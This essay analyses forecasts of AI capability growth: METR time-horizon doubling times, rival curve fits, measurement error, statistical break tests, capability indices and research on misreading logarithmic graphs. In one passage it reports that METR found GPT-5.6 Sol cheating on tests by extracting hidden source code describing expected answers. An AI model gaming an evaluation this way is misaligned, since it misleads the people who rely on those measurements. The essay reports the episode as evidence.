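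Later models exceeded the fitted curve's ceiling of three and a half hours, which refutes that curve. The data up to November 2025 may still have been compatible with more than one shape, and sigmoids in general remain possible because anyone can refit one with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling. Putting the midpoint at Opus 4.6, for example, gives a ceiling of about 24 hours. But a sigmoid isn't useful for forecasting if its ceiling has to be changed after every release.

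The same models also exceeded the forecast from METR's original straight line. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives less than three hours a year later, or less than four after the same adjustment for the newer suite. Opus 4.6 was well above both figures. Alexander's example is strong evidence against an early plateau but only weak evidence for any particular exponential.

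### Four trajectories that fit about equally well

A 2026 LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes a better case for uncertainty about the trend's shape. METR fits its trend line to the estimated horizons as if they were exact. The post's author instead estimated everything at once, using an item response model of the kind educational testers use to compare students who have sat different exams. As in the formula behind the ECI, each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a steepness. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty, which METR's method doesn't allow.

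The analysis then assumes four paths for ability over time. A linear path gives exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic path gives superexponential growth. A power law can give growth that is faster or slower than exponential. The saturating path is an S-curve in ability, so its ceiling is on the logarithm of the horizon rather than on the horizon itself.

All four curves predicted individual results left out of the fit about equally well, but they reach horizons of one month and 125 years at quite different dates. The post takes the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder. The table gives the mean date and the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true date with 95% probability if the model is right.

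| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

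The first three paths differ by ten months on the first threshold and by more than two and a half years on the second. The saturating path gives a very different forecast. The author concluded that forecasters have to choose among the paths based on their prior beliefs.

When the author let the power law bend either way, it bent upwards, so the data did not support slower-than-exponential growth of that form. The author also fitted a curve with a singularity, but its estimated date hardly moved from where the prior assumptions had put it. For the linear path, the estimated doubling time was 4.3 months, close to METR's own recent figure. All the intervals are too narrow because the author treated the human times as exact.

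A METR researcher replied in the comments that the post had used only data from METR's newer suite, although METR has data going back to GPT-2. The researcher expected the quadratic and saturating curves to fit the whole period badly, and guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit best. The author reran the analysis with all the models, and the four curves were again nearly tied. But none of them handled a visible kink in the longer series around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 well. The author preferred to leave the older models out. In January 2026, METR had likewise found that replacing its newer estimates with those from the new suite left the long-run doubling time at 196 days but made the trend slightly less straight.

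METR staff objected more to the post's claims about 80% horizons. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. The author got about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about five minutes for a random task of the same length, because very hard tasks greatly lower the average success rate. The author accused METR of overstating 80% horizons roughly tenfold by ignoring the hard tasks. The METR researcher replied that METR's logistic curve already includes the hard and easy tasks of each length, which makes it shallower. The author withdrew the claim that METR was measuring tasks of average difficulty, but didn't accept that METR's figure was right for random ones.

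A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. The statistician guessed that the author had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. If so, the tenfold gap is mostly an artefact. The post says that the gap moves the forecast dates by no more than about a year, but on the linear path it moves the one-month threshold by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

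### Scoring the curves on later models

A curve can predict a left-out result from 2025 well and still be useless for 2027, because the other 2025 results show roughly where the missing one should be. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test closer to real forecasting. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the logarithms of METR's time horizons, starting with the data up to January 2024. It scored each curve on AI models released later, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the next six months.

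Of the eight shapes Epoch AI tested, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards fit almost as well, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. None of the eight shapes was an S-curve, and most could bend only upwards. The pair of lines and a line with a single break could have shown a slowdown, but not a gradual approach to a ceiling. The results are therefore evidence against a single unbroken straight line since 2023, but they don't test for saturation.

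Epoch AI agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning models changed the trend in late 2024. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, the boost from reasoning wears off around mid-2026, while extending Epoch AI's second line implies that the faster pace will continue. Data from 2025 could not have decided between these forecasts, because a rising sigmoid and a steep straight line look alike over a year or so.

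The kink may be partly due to how METR measures difficulty. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability moves a model through the whole range. Leading models' time horizons rose from about four minutes to about 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, and even a steady rise in ability would have produced a burst of growth during that period. Above 30 minutes, each doubling takes a larger gain in ability, so a steady rise should have looked like a slowdown. But horizons kept growing quickly in 2025 and early 2026. On Fithian's scale, recent progress is therefore harder to reconcile with ability levelling off.

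All these fits predate the measurements in METR's November 2026 update, which are the first real test of the two-part model's plateau. That model diverges from METR's exponential in July 2026. Newsroom America reported in November that growth was still exponential, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which counts against a plateau starting in the summer. But a few months is a short time, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

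## How the start date, a short series and measurement error change the trend

People who agree that METR's chart shows a straight line can still disagree about how steep it is. METR has published doubling times from 89 to 207 days, which differ mostly because the lines start in different years. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, at each doubling time, starting from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This increase is 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings.

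| Models behind the slope | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | April 2028 |
| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |
| Recent models, new tasks (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 10-fold | March 2027 |

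The three middle rows come from one METR update, so they differ only in the line's start date. The last row comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the 3.6-month figure from a report in The Information.

All five forecasts start from the same model on the same day, yet the dates they predict differ by up to 15 months. There are decent arguments for several start dates. Forecasters might leave out everything before 2024 because they think reasoning models changed how AI improves, or go back to GPT-2 because they distrust short runs of data.

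A single model affects the trend more when the window is shorter. On METR's older task suite, a line from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November has a doubling time of almost nine months, which looks like a slowdown. A line from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than a week after Codex Max, has a doubling time of about four and a half months.

### What METR has measured since February 2026

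GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, 210 days after Opus 4.6. For that date, the 89-day line gives a horizon of 62 hours, the 131-day line gives 37 hours and the 207-day line gives 24 hours. Faisal reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the 131-day line came closest.

Naam describes a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths rather than testing the models on long tasks. This works only if the old relationship between scores and task lengths still holds.

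The two measurements are too uncertain to single out the 131-day line as the best. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 8 hours, the 89-day line reaches 41 hours in September. If it was 20 hours, the 207-day line reaches 40 hours. Both starting values are well inside the interval, so even the fastest and slowest slopes in the table are compatible with the two measurements.

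METR's measurements between those two don't help much. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring, has only a lower bound of 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol's horizon could be from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable. On the 89-day line, the range covers more than a year of progress.

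### How large the errors are

The suite behind most of these figures has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a human one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours, but The Decoder counts only five of 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the length at which it fails half the time.

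The task lengths are also uncertain. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks with only a researcher's estimate, 80% of the estimates come within a factor of four. These errors don't fully cancel out among the tasks rated longest, which are rated that way partly because someone overestimated them. A model that solves them therefore gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

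The fitting method can also produce odd results. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve flatter. Because the suite has no very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

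METR tried a number of other changes, which the table summarises.

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting the fitting software in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |
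| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

Most of the changes lower the newest horizons, but generally not enough to move them outside the published intervals. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted results on unseen tasks better than the other success curves METR tried. As I read METR's adjusted figures, this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

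The 40% drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in nearly all. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the note's author suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice.

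### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line moves up on the logarithmic axis and its slope stays the same. Many complaints about METR's data concern errors of this kind. For example, METR estimates that averaging human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people are slower or faster than typical engineers by the same factor on every task, that is a good objection to the claim that Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks, but it doesn't affect the doubling time.

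An error tilts the line if it affects newer models more than older ones. For a line through two models released W days apart, with horizons h1 and h2, the doubling time is

T = W / log2(h2/h1)

If the later time horizon, h2, is too high by a factor of two, the line contains one doubling too many. This error matters more when the line covers fewer doublings. From GPT-2, at two seconds, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled 14.4 times in seven years, or once every 177 days. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, there would be 13.4 doublings, or one every 190 days. From GPT-5, at three hours on the newer suite, to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled only twice in 182 days, or once every 91 days. Lowering Opus 4.6 to 6 hours would leave one doubling in 182 days.

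METR's main reply to its critics is that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would barely change the long-run doubling time. That range is 13.3 doublings, so a twofold error between the shortest and longest tasks would change the slope by about 8%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, supports METR on this. It accounts for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

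ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could still change the slope of the line but couldn't be tested with the available data. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimates, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Suppose a typical professional would need ten hours for the tasks that METR lists at five, while the one-minute tasks are accurate. Going from the one-minute tasks to the long ones then takes 9.2 doublings instead of 8.2, so the true doubling time is 11% shorter.

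METR's reply works for the seven-year average but much less well for the claim that growth has sped up, because that claim depends on the last few doublings, where the errors are largest. METR also reports a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR has systematically misjudged their length, it could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 as well.

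The corrections in the March note show how much this could matter. They barely changed the horizons of models released before Opus 4.5, so in the next table GPT-5 stays at three hours and only the figure for Opus 4.6 changes.

| Version of the Opus 4.6 horizon | Horizon | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours | 91 days |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 135 days |
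| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 144 days |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 219 days |

Depending on the corrections, the same two models can support the shortest doubling time METR has published or one longer than any it has published. Lee was right to say in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

A line through many models is less fragile than this. If ten models are evenly spaced in time and the last one is too high by one doubling, the fitted line rises by about half a doubling too much over the whole period. The March correction to METR's software would have lengthened the 89-day doubling time to 93 days at most. But METR fits its trend to models that set a record when they came out, and a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement is too high. This effect grows as the measurements get noisier, which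 tilts the line upwards.

The evidence for acceleration looks much stronger over a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025, and if Astra's was 40 hours in September 2026, horizons grew 48-fold in just over 18 months, doubling about every 100 days. At 207 days per doubling, they would have grown only about sixfold. If the slower pace still held, measurement errors and changes of suite would have to explain a factor of more than seven, but the two corrections combined in the last row of the table amount to a factor of 2.25. Growth since early 2025 was therefore very probably faster than the old long-run trend, but the data aren't enough to determine whether horizons double every 89 days or every 131.

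### How to test for a break

Comparing slopes from different windows is an informal way to look for a regime change. The usual formal way is to fit a line with a kink:

log2 h = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Before the break date τ, the slope is b. Afterwards it is b + c. If c is zero, there was no break.

The line with a kink will always fit at least as well as the plain one, since it can copy the plain one by setting c to zero. Statisticians therefore charge a penalty for extra parameters. One common version is the Bayesian information criterion:

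BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. A kink adds two parameters, c and τ. With 15 models, it has to reduce RSS by at least 30% to lower the BIC, but with 60 models a 13% reduction is enough.

People tend to choose the break date after looking at the graph, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose there is no break, and an analyst tests one date with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests on ten dates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates use much of the same data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The analyst therefore needs either a reason for the date that doesn't come from the graph or stronger evidence for the break.

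A short series also makes it hard to distinguish a kink from a one-off jump. If one model is much better than its predecessors and progress then continues at the old pace, a line with a kink may fit the next few models quite well. But extending that line would give the wrong forecast, because after a jump the old slope is still the right one to extend.

### The ECI in April 2024

Epoch AI has found a break of this kind in the Epoch Capabilities Index. After April 2024, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the horizon doubled every seven to eight months before the break and every four months after it. These doubling times are similar to those in METR's series for the long-run trend and for recent years, respectively.

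April 2024 isn't an obvious date to choose in advance, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later. If the date came from the fit, the break has to pass the tougher test. The evidence for a break is that the speed-up is large and that METR's tasks show one at roughly the same time. The two measures share many of the same models, so they aren't independent, but they don't have the same measurement errors. For example, a shortage of 20-hour programming tasks could distort METR's trend, but not the trend in an index built from dozens of other benchmarks.

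The index offers less support for a second acceleration in early 2026. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph by Naam in which Claude Mythos Preview is close to the existing ECI trend. Many people had taken the same model's time horizon as a sign that progress was speeding up again.

### Anthropic's index after October 2025

The main evidence for a second acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses this version. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

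The interval excludes 1, so on METR's main analysis the break isn't just noise. But the break gets weaker when METR changes the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. The choice between a jump and a lasting change of slope depends largely on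 these three models, which outsiders can't test.

The baseline is the other weak point. The 1.9 figure is the new slope divided by the old one, so it can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 36% faster than the measured baseline, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

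Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading companies. Epoch AI's break makes this more plausible, because the best models in the industry were already improving at the faster pace for nearly all of METR's main comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress looks slow in those months, the company may have been falling behind and then recovering. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rival models.

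METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. Another year of scores would be a good test of the catch-up explanation. A company that has caught up can't keep gaining by catching up, so its pace should fall back towards the industry's. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at nearly twice the old rate while it is in the lead, a slow baseline will be a much less convincing explanation.

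## How people read logarithmic graphs, and what the scale hides

On a logarithmic chart that goes from two seconds to 66 hours, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) takes up about a fifth of the height. On a linear chart it would take up more than nine tenths, so the same measurement looks much less certain. Experiments on how people read the two scales, often using graphs of epidemics, have found that both cause mistakes.

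### Expecting too little growth

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of an invented pollution index, which rose from 3 to 148, and asked them to predict its value five years after the last one. At the same rate of growth, the index would reach about 22,000. Nine out of ten subjects guessed less than half of that.

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias." According to Wagenaar and Timmers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people continue a series that follows e^(bx) roughly as if the exponent were βbx, with β typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 who sees a quantity double every year would expect it to grow by only about 15% a year from then on.

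Hamann's *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022) treats the 1975 experiment as a case study of flawed research that may become self-fulfilling. One difficulty is that a low guess is a mistake only if the growth continues. A subject who doubted that pollution could keep nearly tripling every year was reasoning like someone who expects an AI trend to slow.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate linear and exponential trends, either by pointing to a spot on the graph or by giving a number. People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, apparently because they sometimes mistook the curve for a quadratic, which grows more slowly later on. This bias was smaller with a logarithmic axis, with a smooth curve instead of noisy points, and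 among people who knew more mathematics.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic appeared on linear and logarithmic graphs, with an axis that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. Guesses from the linear graphs were too low. For the faster epidemics, they were worst when the axis ended at 10,000, which made the early growth look flat. Guesses from the logarithmic graphs were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the three fastest, the logarithmic graphs had little advantage over a linear graph that ended at 1,000.

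The way growth is described also affects how well people judge it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment with 227 students from outside science and engineering. Schonger and Sele described growth to 116 of them as a percentage rate and to the other 111 as a doubling time, and found much less bias in the doubling-time group. So METR is probably right to quote doubling times.

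Exponential growth bias may well explain why people are surprised by what a few more doublings would bring. It isn't evidence that those doublings will happen, though defenders of straight-line forecasts could use it to explain why so many people expect AI progress to slow down.

### Misjudging sizes and differences

People may read a logarithmic axis as if it were linear. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,074 American residents to see a linear or a logarithmic graph of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. They asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. The regression results show that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection,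 the figures were 92% and 10%. The 10% figure is far worse than guessing, so the flattening curve must have misled people.

The participants also forecast total deaths one week ahead. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a figure within the 95% interval of a standard statistical forecast. The logarithmic group's forecasts tended to be too high. People who saw the linear graph were also more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer. But Romano and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment in which the scale had no effect on support for confinement.

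Scientific training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Menge, MacPherson and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On the main measure of understanding, 93% of respondents read linear graphs correctly, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. For one item, the figures were 86% and 9%.

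Duncan Menge adds in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, a blog post about the survey, that respondents' confidence was unrelated to their understanding. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the article partly because a referee misread distances of 1 to 100 metres on its logarithmic axes as 10^1 to 10^100 metres. The survey didn't test graphs with only one logarithmic axis, the kind AI forecasters use.

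In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier experiments disagreed about whether linear or logarithmic scales work better because some tested graph reading and others tested prediction. They gave 95 students in Lithuania a graph of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries and set both kinds of task. The table shows the share of correct answers.

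| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value between two labels | 86% | 42% |
| Say when one country's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, students had to read a point halfway between the axis labels 100 and 1,000. The correct answer was about 300, but many chose 500. The same mistake is easy to make on a chart of time horizons, where the point halfway between one hour and 16 hours is four hours, not eight and a half.

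When Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students for a number instead of a path, those with the linear graph guessed too low and those with the logarithmic graph guessed too high. Two slides of explanation raised correct answers to the first task from 35% to 89% among computer science students with the logarithmic graph, but language students barely improved on that task.

Neither the linear nor the logarithmic scale is clearly better for noticing a bend. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024), in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, showed people sets of 20 small graphs, one of which curved more or less than the rest, and asked which looked most different. Each scale had a slight advantage for some combinations of curves.

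None of these experiments tested AI forecasters. The computer science students are probably the closest match, and before the explanation they did no better than the language students. Forecasters usually fit their lines with software and know how the axis works, so they may avoid the crudest errors. Many investors and journalists who read the same charts don't have that experience.

### The same gap at one minute and at one week

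Someone can read a logarithmic axis correctly and still underestimate the errors on it. A chart 16 centimetres tall that runs from two seconds to 40 hours covers about 16 doublings, so each takes up about one centimetre. If the true horizon is one minute and the fitted line gives two, the point is one centimetre from the line and the error is one minute. If the true horizon is 40 hours and the line gives 80, the gap at the same scale is still one centimetre, but the error is 40 hours, a full working week.

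A forecast error looks smaller on a logarithmic chart of the same size that covers a larger range. If a 16-centimetre axis covered 32 doublings, a factor-of-two error would take up only half a centimetre, although the forecast would be no better.

The choice of scale can also make a relationship look stronger than it is. *La perception des graphiques* (Dehaene, 2025) describes a 1982 experiment by Cleveland, Diaconis and McGill in which people judged how strongly two variables were related. They judged the same correlation to be stronger when a wider scale squeezed the points into a more compact cloud.

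### A high R² can come from a wide range

The usual number for how well a line fits has a similar weakness. For a straight line fitted to logarithms,

R² = 1 − (variance of the points around the line) / (total variance of the points)

The total variance grows with the range of the data, so a wide range raises R² even if the errors stay the same.

Suppose the points are spread evenly over 14 doublings. The variance of an even spread is the square of its width divided by 12, which is 14²/12, or 16.3. A typical scatter of a factor of 1.5 is log2(1.5), or 0.585 doublings, whose square is 0.34. Adding the two gives a total variance of about 16.7, so

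R² = 1 − 0.34/16.7 ≈ 0.98

The next table repeats the calculation for narrower ranges and a larger scatter.

| Range of the data | R² with scatter of a factor of 1.5 | R² with scatter of a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 doublings | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 7 doublings | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 4 doublings | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 doublings | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The forecaster's typical miss is the same in every row of the first column. An R² of 0.98 makes that miss sound negligible, yet if the line gives 40 hours for a model, the actual horizon could easily be 27 or 60. METR's exponential also has an R² of 0.98, over a similarly wide range. That is good evidence that horizons have grown enormously and fairly steadily, but it is little help in predicting the next model's horizon.

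A high R² doesn't show that a trend is straight on a logarithmic plot. Suppose a quantity is measured without error for seven years, and its doubling time drops from nine months to four and a half halfway through. A straight line fitted to the logarithms still has an R² of 0.97, with a doubling time of six months. The line is too low by a factor of 2.2 at the end of the data, and if the faster growth continues, it will be too low by a factor of 3.6 a year later.

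In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For a long time, many people took such a line as proof of a power law. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) tested 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. They fitted a power law to each, generated artificial data from the fit, and checked whether the real data strayed further from the fitted curve than the artificial data usually did. Seven data sets failed the test.

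Some of the data sets that passed the test fitted other distributions about as well as a power law. One common alternative, the log-normal distribution, is a parabola on a log-log plot, and a short piece of a wide parabola looks straight. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman studied how often values of different sizes occur, not growth over time, so their failure rate doesn't apply to AI trends, but their method of comparing alternatives does. A straight line is good evidence for an exponential only if the plausible alternatives fit worse.

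### When a logarithmic axis is right, and what to add to it

These problems don't justify plotting time horizons only on a linear axis. On a linear chart 16 centimetres tall that ends at 12 hours, a one-minute horizon would be a fifth of a millimetre above zero, and the first several years of the trend would be invisible. A logarithmic axis is the right choice when measurements are typically off by the same factor whatever their size. METR's error bars roughly fit this pattern, though the estimates for the newest models are less certain even in proportion to their size.

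The logarithmic axis also suits someone forecasting a date. A factor-of-two error moves the date by one doubling time whether the line is at one minute or one week, so for them the one-centimetre gap is the correct size at both ends of the chart. But a manager deciding which projects to give to an AI would care much more about the difference between 40 and 80 hours than between one minute and two.

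A plot of an AI trend needs a prediction interval, the range where the next model should fall. This is wider than a confidence band around the line, which only covers uncertainty about the average trend. If models typically scatter around the line by a factor of 1.5, a 95% prediction interval extends at least a factor of 2.2 in each direction. Where the line gives 40 hours, the interval runs from about 18 to 88 hours at least. The interval gets wider the further the line is extended into the future, because the slope is also uncertain.

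That interval still depends on the assumption that the trend stays straight. To let readers judge that assumption, the plot should show the residuals, the gaps between the points and the line, in a separate panel, labelled as factors. In the seven-year example, the residuals would form an obvious V, with the points above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. The plot should also extend rival fits, such as a kinked line and an S-curve, past the end of the data, where they diverge.

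Dehaene recommends putting more labels on the axis of a logarithmic graph, which would help people read values correctly. He also suggests drawing the best-fitting exponential over noisy points so that people don't underestimate the growth. This is sensible when the process is known to be exponential. But people disagree about whether AI trends are exponential, and drawing the fitted line on an AI chart makes exponential growth look more certain than the data justify.

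## How the choice of measure decides the shape of the trend

Progress across the same series of AI models can appear as an exponential, a straight line or an S-curve, depending on what the vertical axis measures. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year, roughly its pace since 2024, and the time horizon doubles with every five points. The table shows four years of such progress, starting from a time horizon of one minute. The broad suite has task lengths evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, while the last column covers only tasks that take a person about an hour. Both scores assume METR's logistic curve with a β of 0.6.

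| Year | Time horizon | Gain in ECI | Score on the broad suite | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 0 | 36% | 3% |
| 1 | 8 minutes | 15 | 53% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 30 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 8.5 hours | 45 | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 68 hours | 60 | 96% | 97% |

The horizon grows exponentially, while the ECI rises in a straight line. The broad score climbs steadily until it reaches its ceiling, and the score on one-hour tasks follows an S-curve. A journalist covering the fourth year could truthfully report either that AI gained only ten points or that its horizon grew by 60 hours.

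In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the models METR has tested to derive a rule of thumb that 80% horizons double with every five points on the index. Epoch AI now measures a rise of 14 points a year, which by this rule implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. OpenAI tracks its own models with an internal version of the index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would imply a doubling every 111 days.

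Small errors in the rule matter. At a pace of 15 points a year, a doubling would take 97 days if it required four points instead of five, and 146 days if it required six. The index also changes when new scores come in. In February 2026, one forecaster used an extended version of it to predict horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Opus came out far ahead. After Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, refitting the index lowered the estimated difficulty of one of the hard benchmarks, and Codex moved slightly ahead.

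### How equal steps in score become doublings

On a suite like the broad one in the table, a model's overall score nearly determines its time horizon. Let s be the score as a fraction, d_min the shortest task length and R the number of doublings between the shortest task and the longest. As long as the horizon h is well inside that range,

s ≈ (log2 h − log2 d_min) / R

and therefore

log2 h ≈ log2 d_min + R · s

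The range from one second to 30 hours spans 16.7 doublings, so every six percentage points of score doubles the horizon. METR's real data roughly follow this rule. On its older suite, o3 solved about 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. Under the rule, Opus 4.5's horizon should be 1.8 times GPT-5's and 2.8 times o3's. The ratios between METR's published horizons are 2.1 and 3.1.

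One critic rebuilt METR's trend from the models' overall scores alone, ignoring which tasks each model had solved and giving every model's logistic curve the same steepness. The time horizons still fell near a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The critic concluded that METR's assumption of a logistic curve almost automatically produces an exponential trend.

A METR staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, accepted much of the arithmetic but said that the logistic curve contributes little to the trend, since quite different curves produce the same one. The staff member instead attributed the trend to task lengths spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, raw scores that rise roughly linearly, and a consistent tendency for models to do worse on longer tasks.

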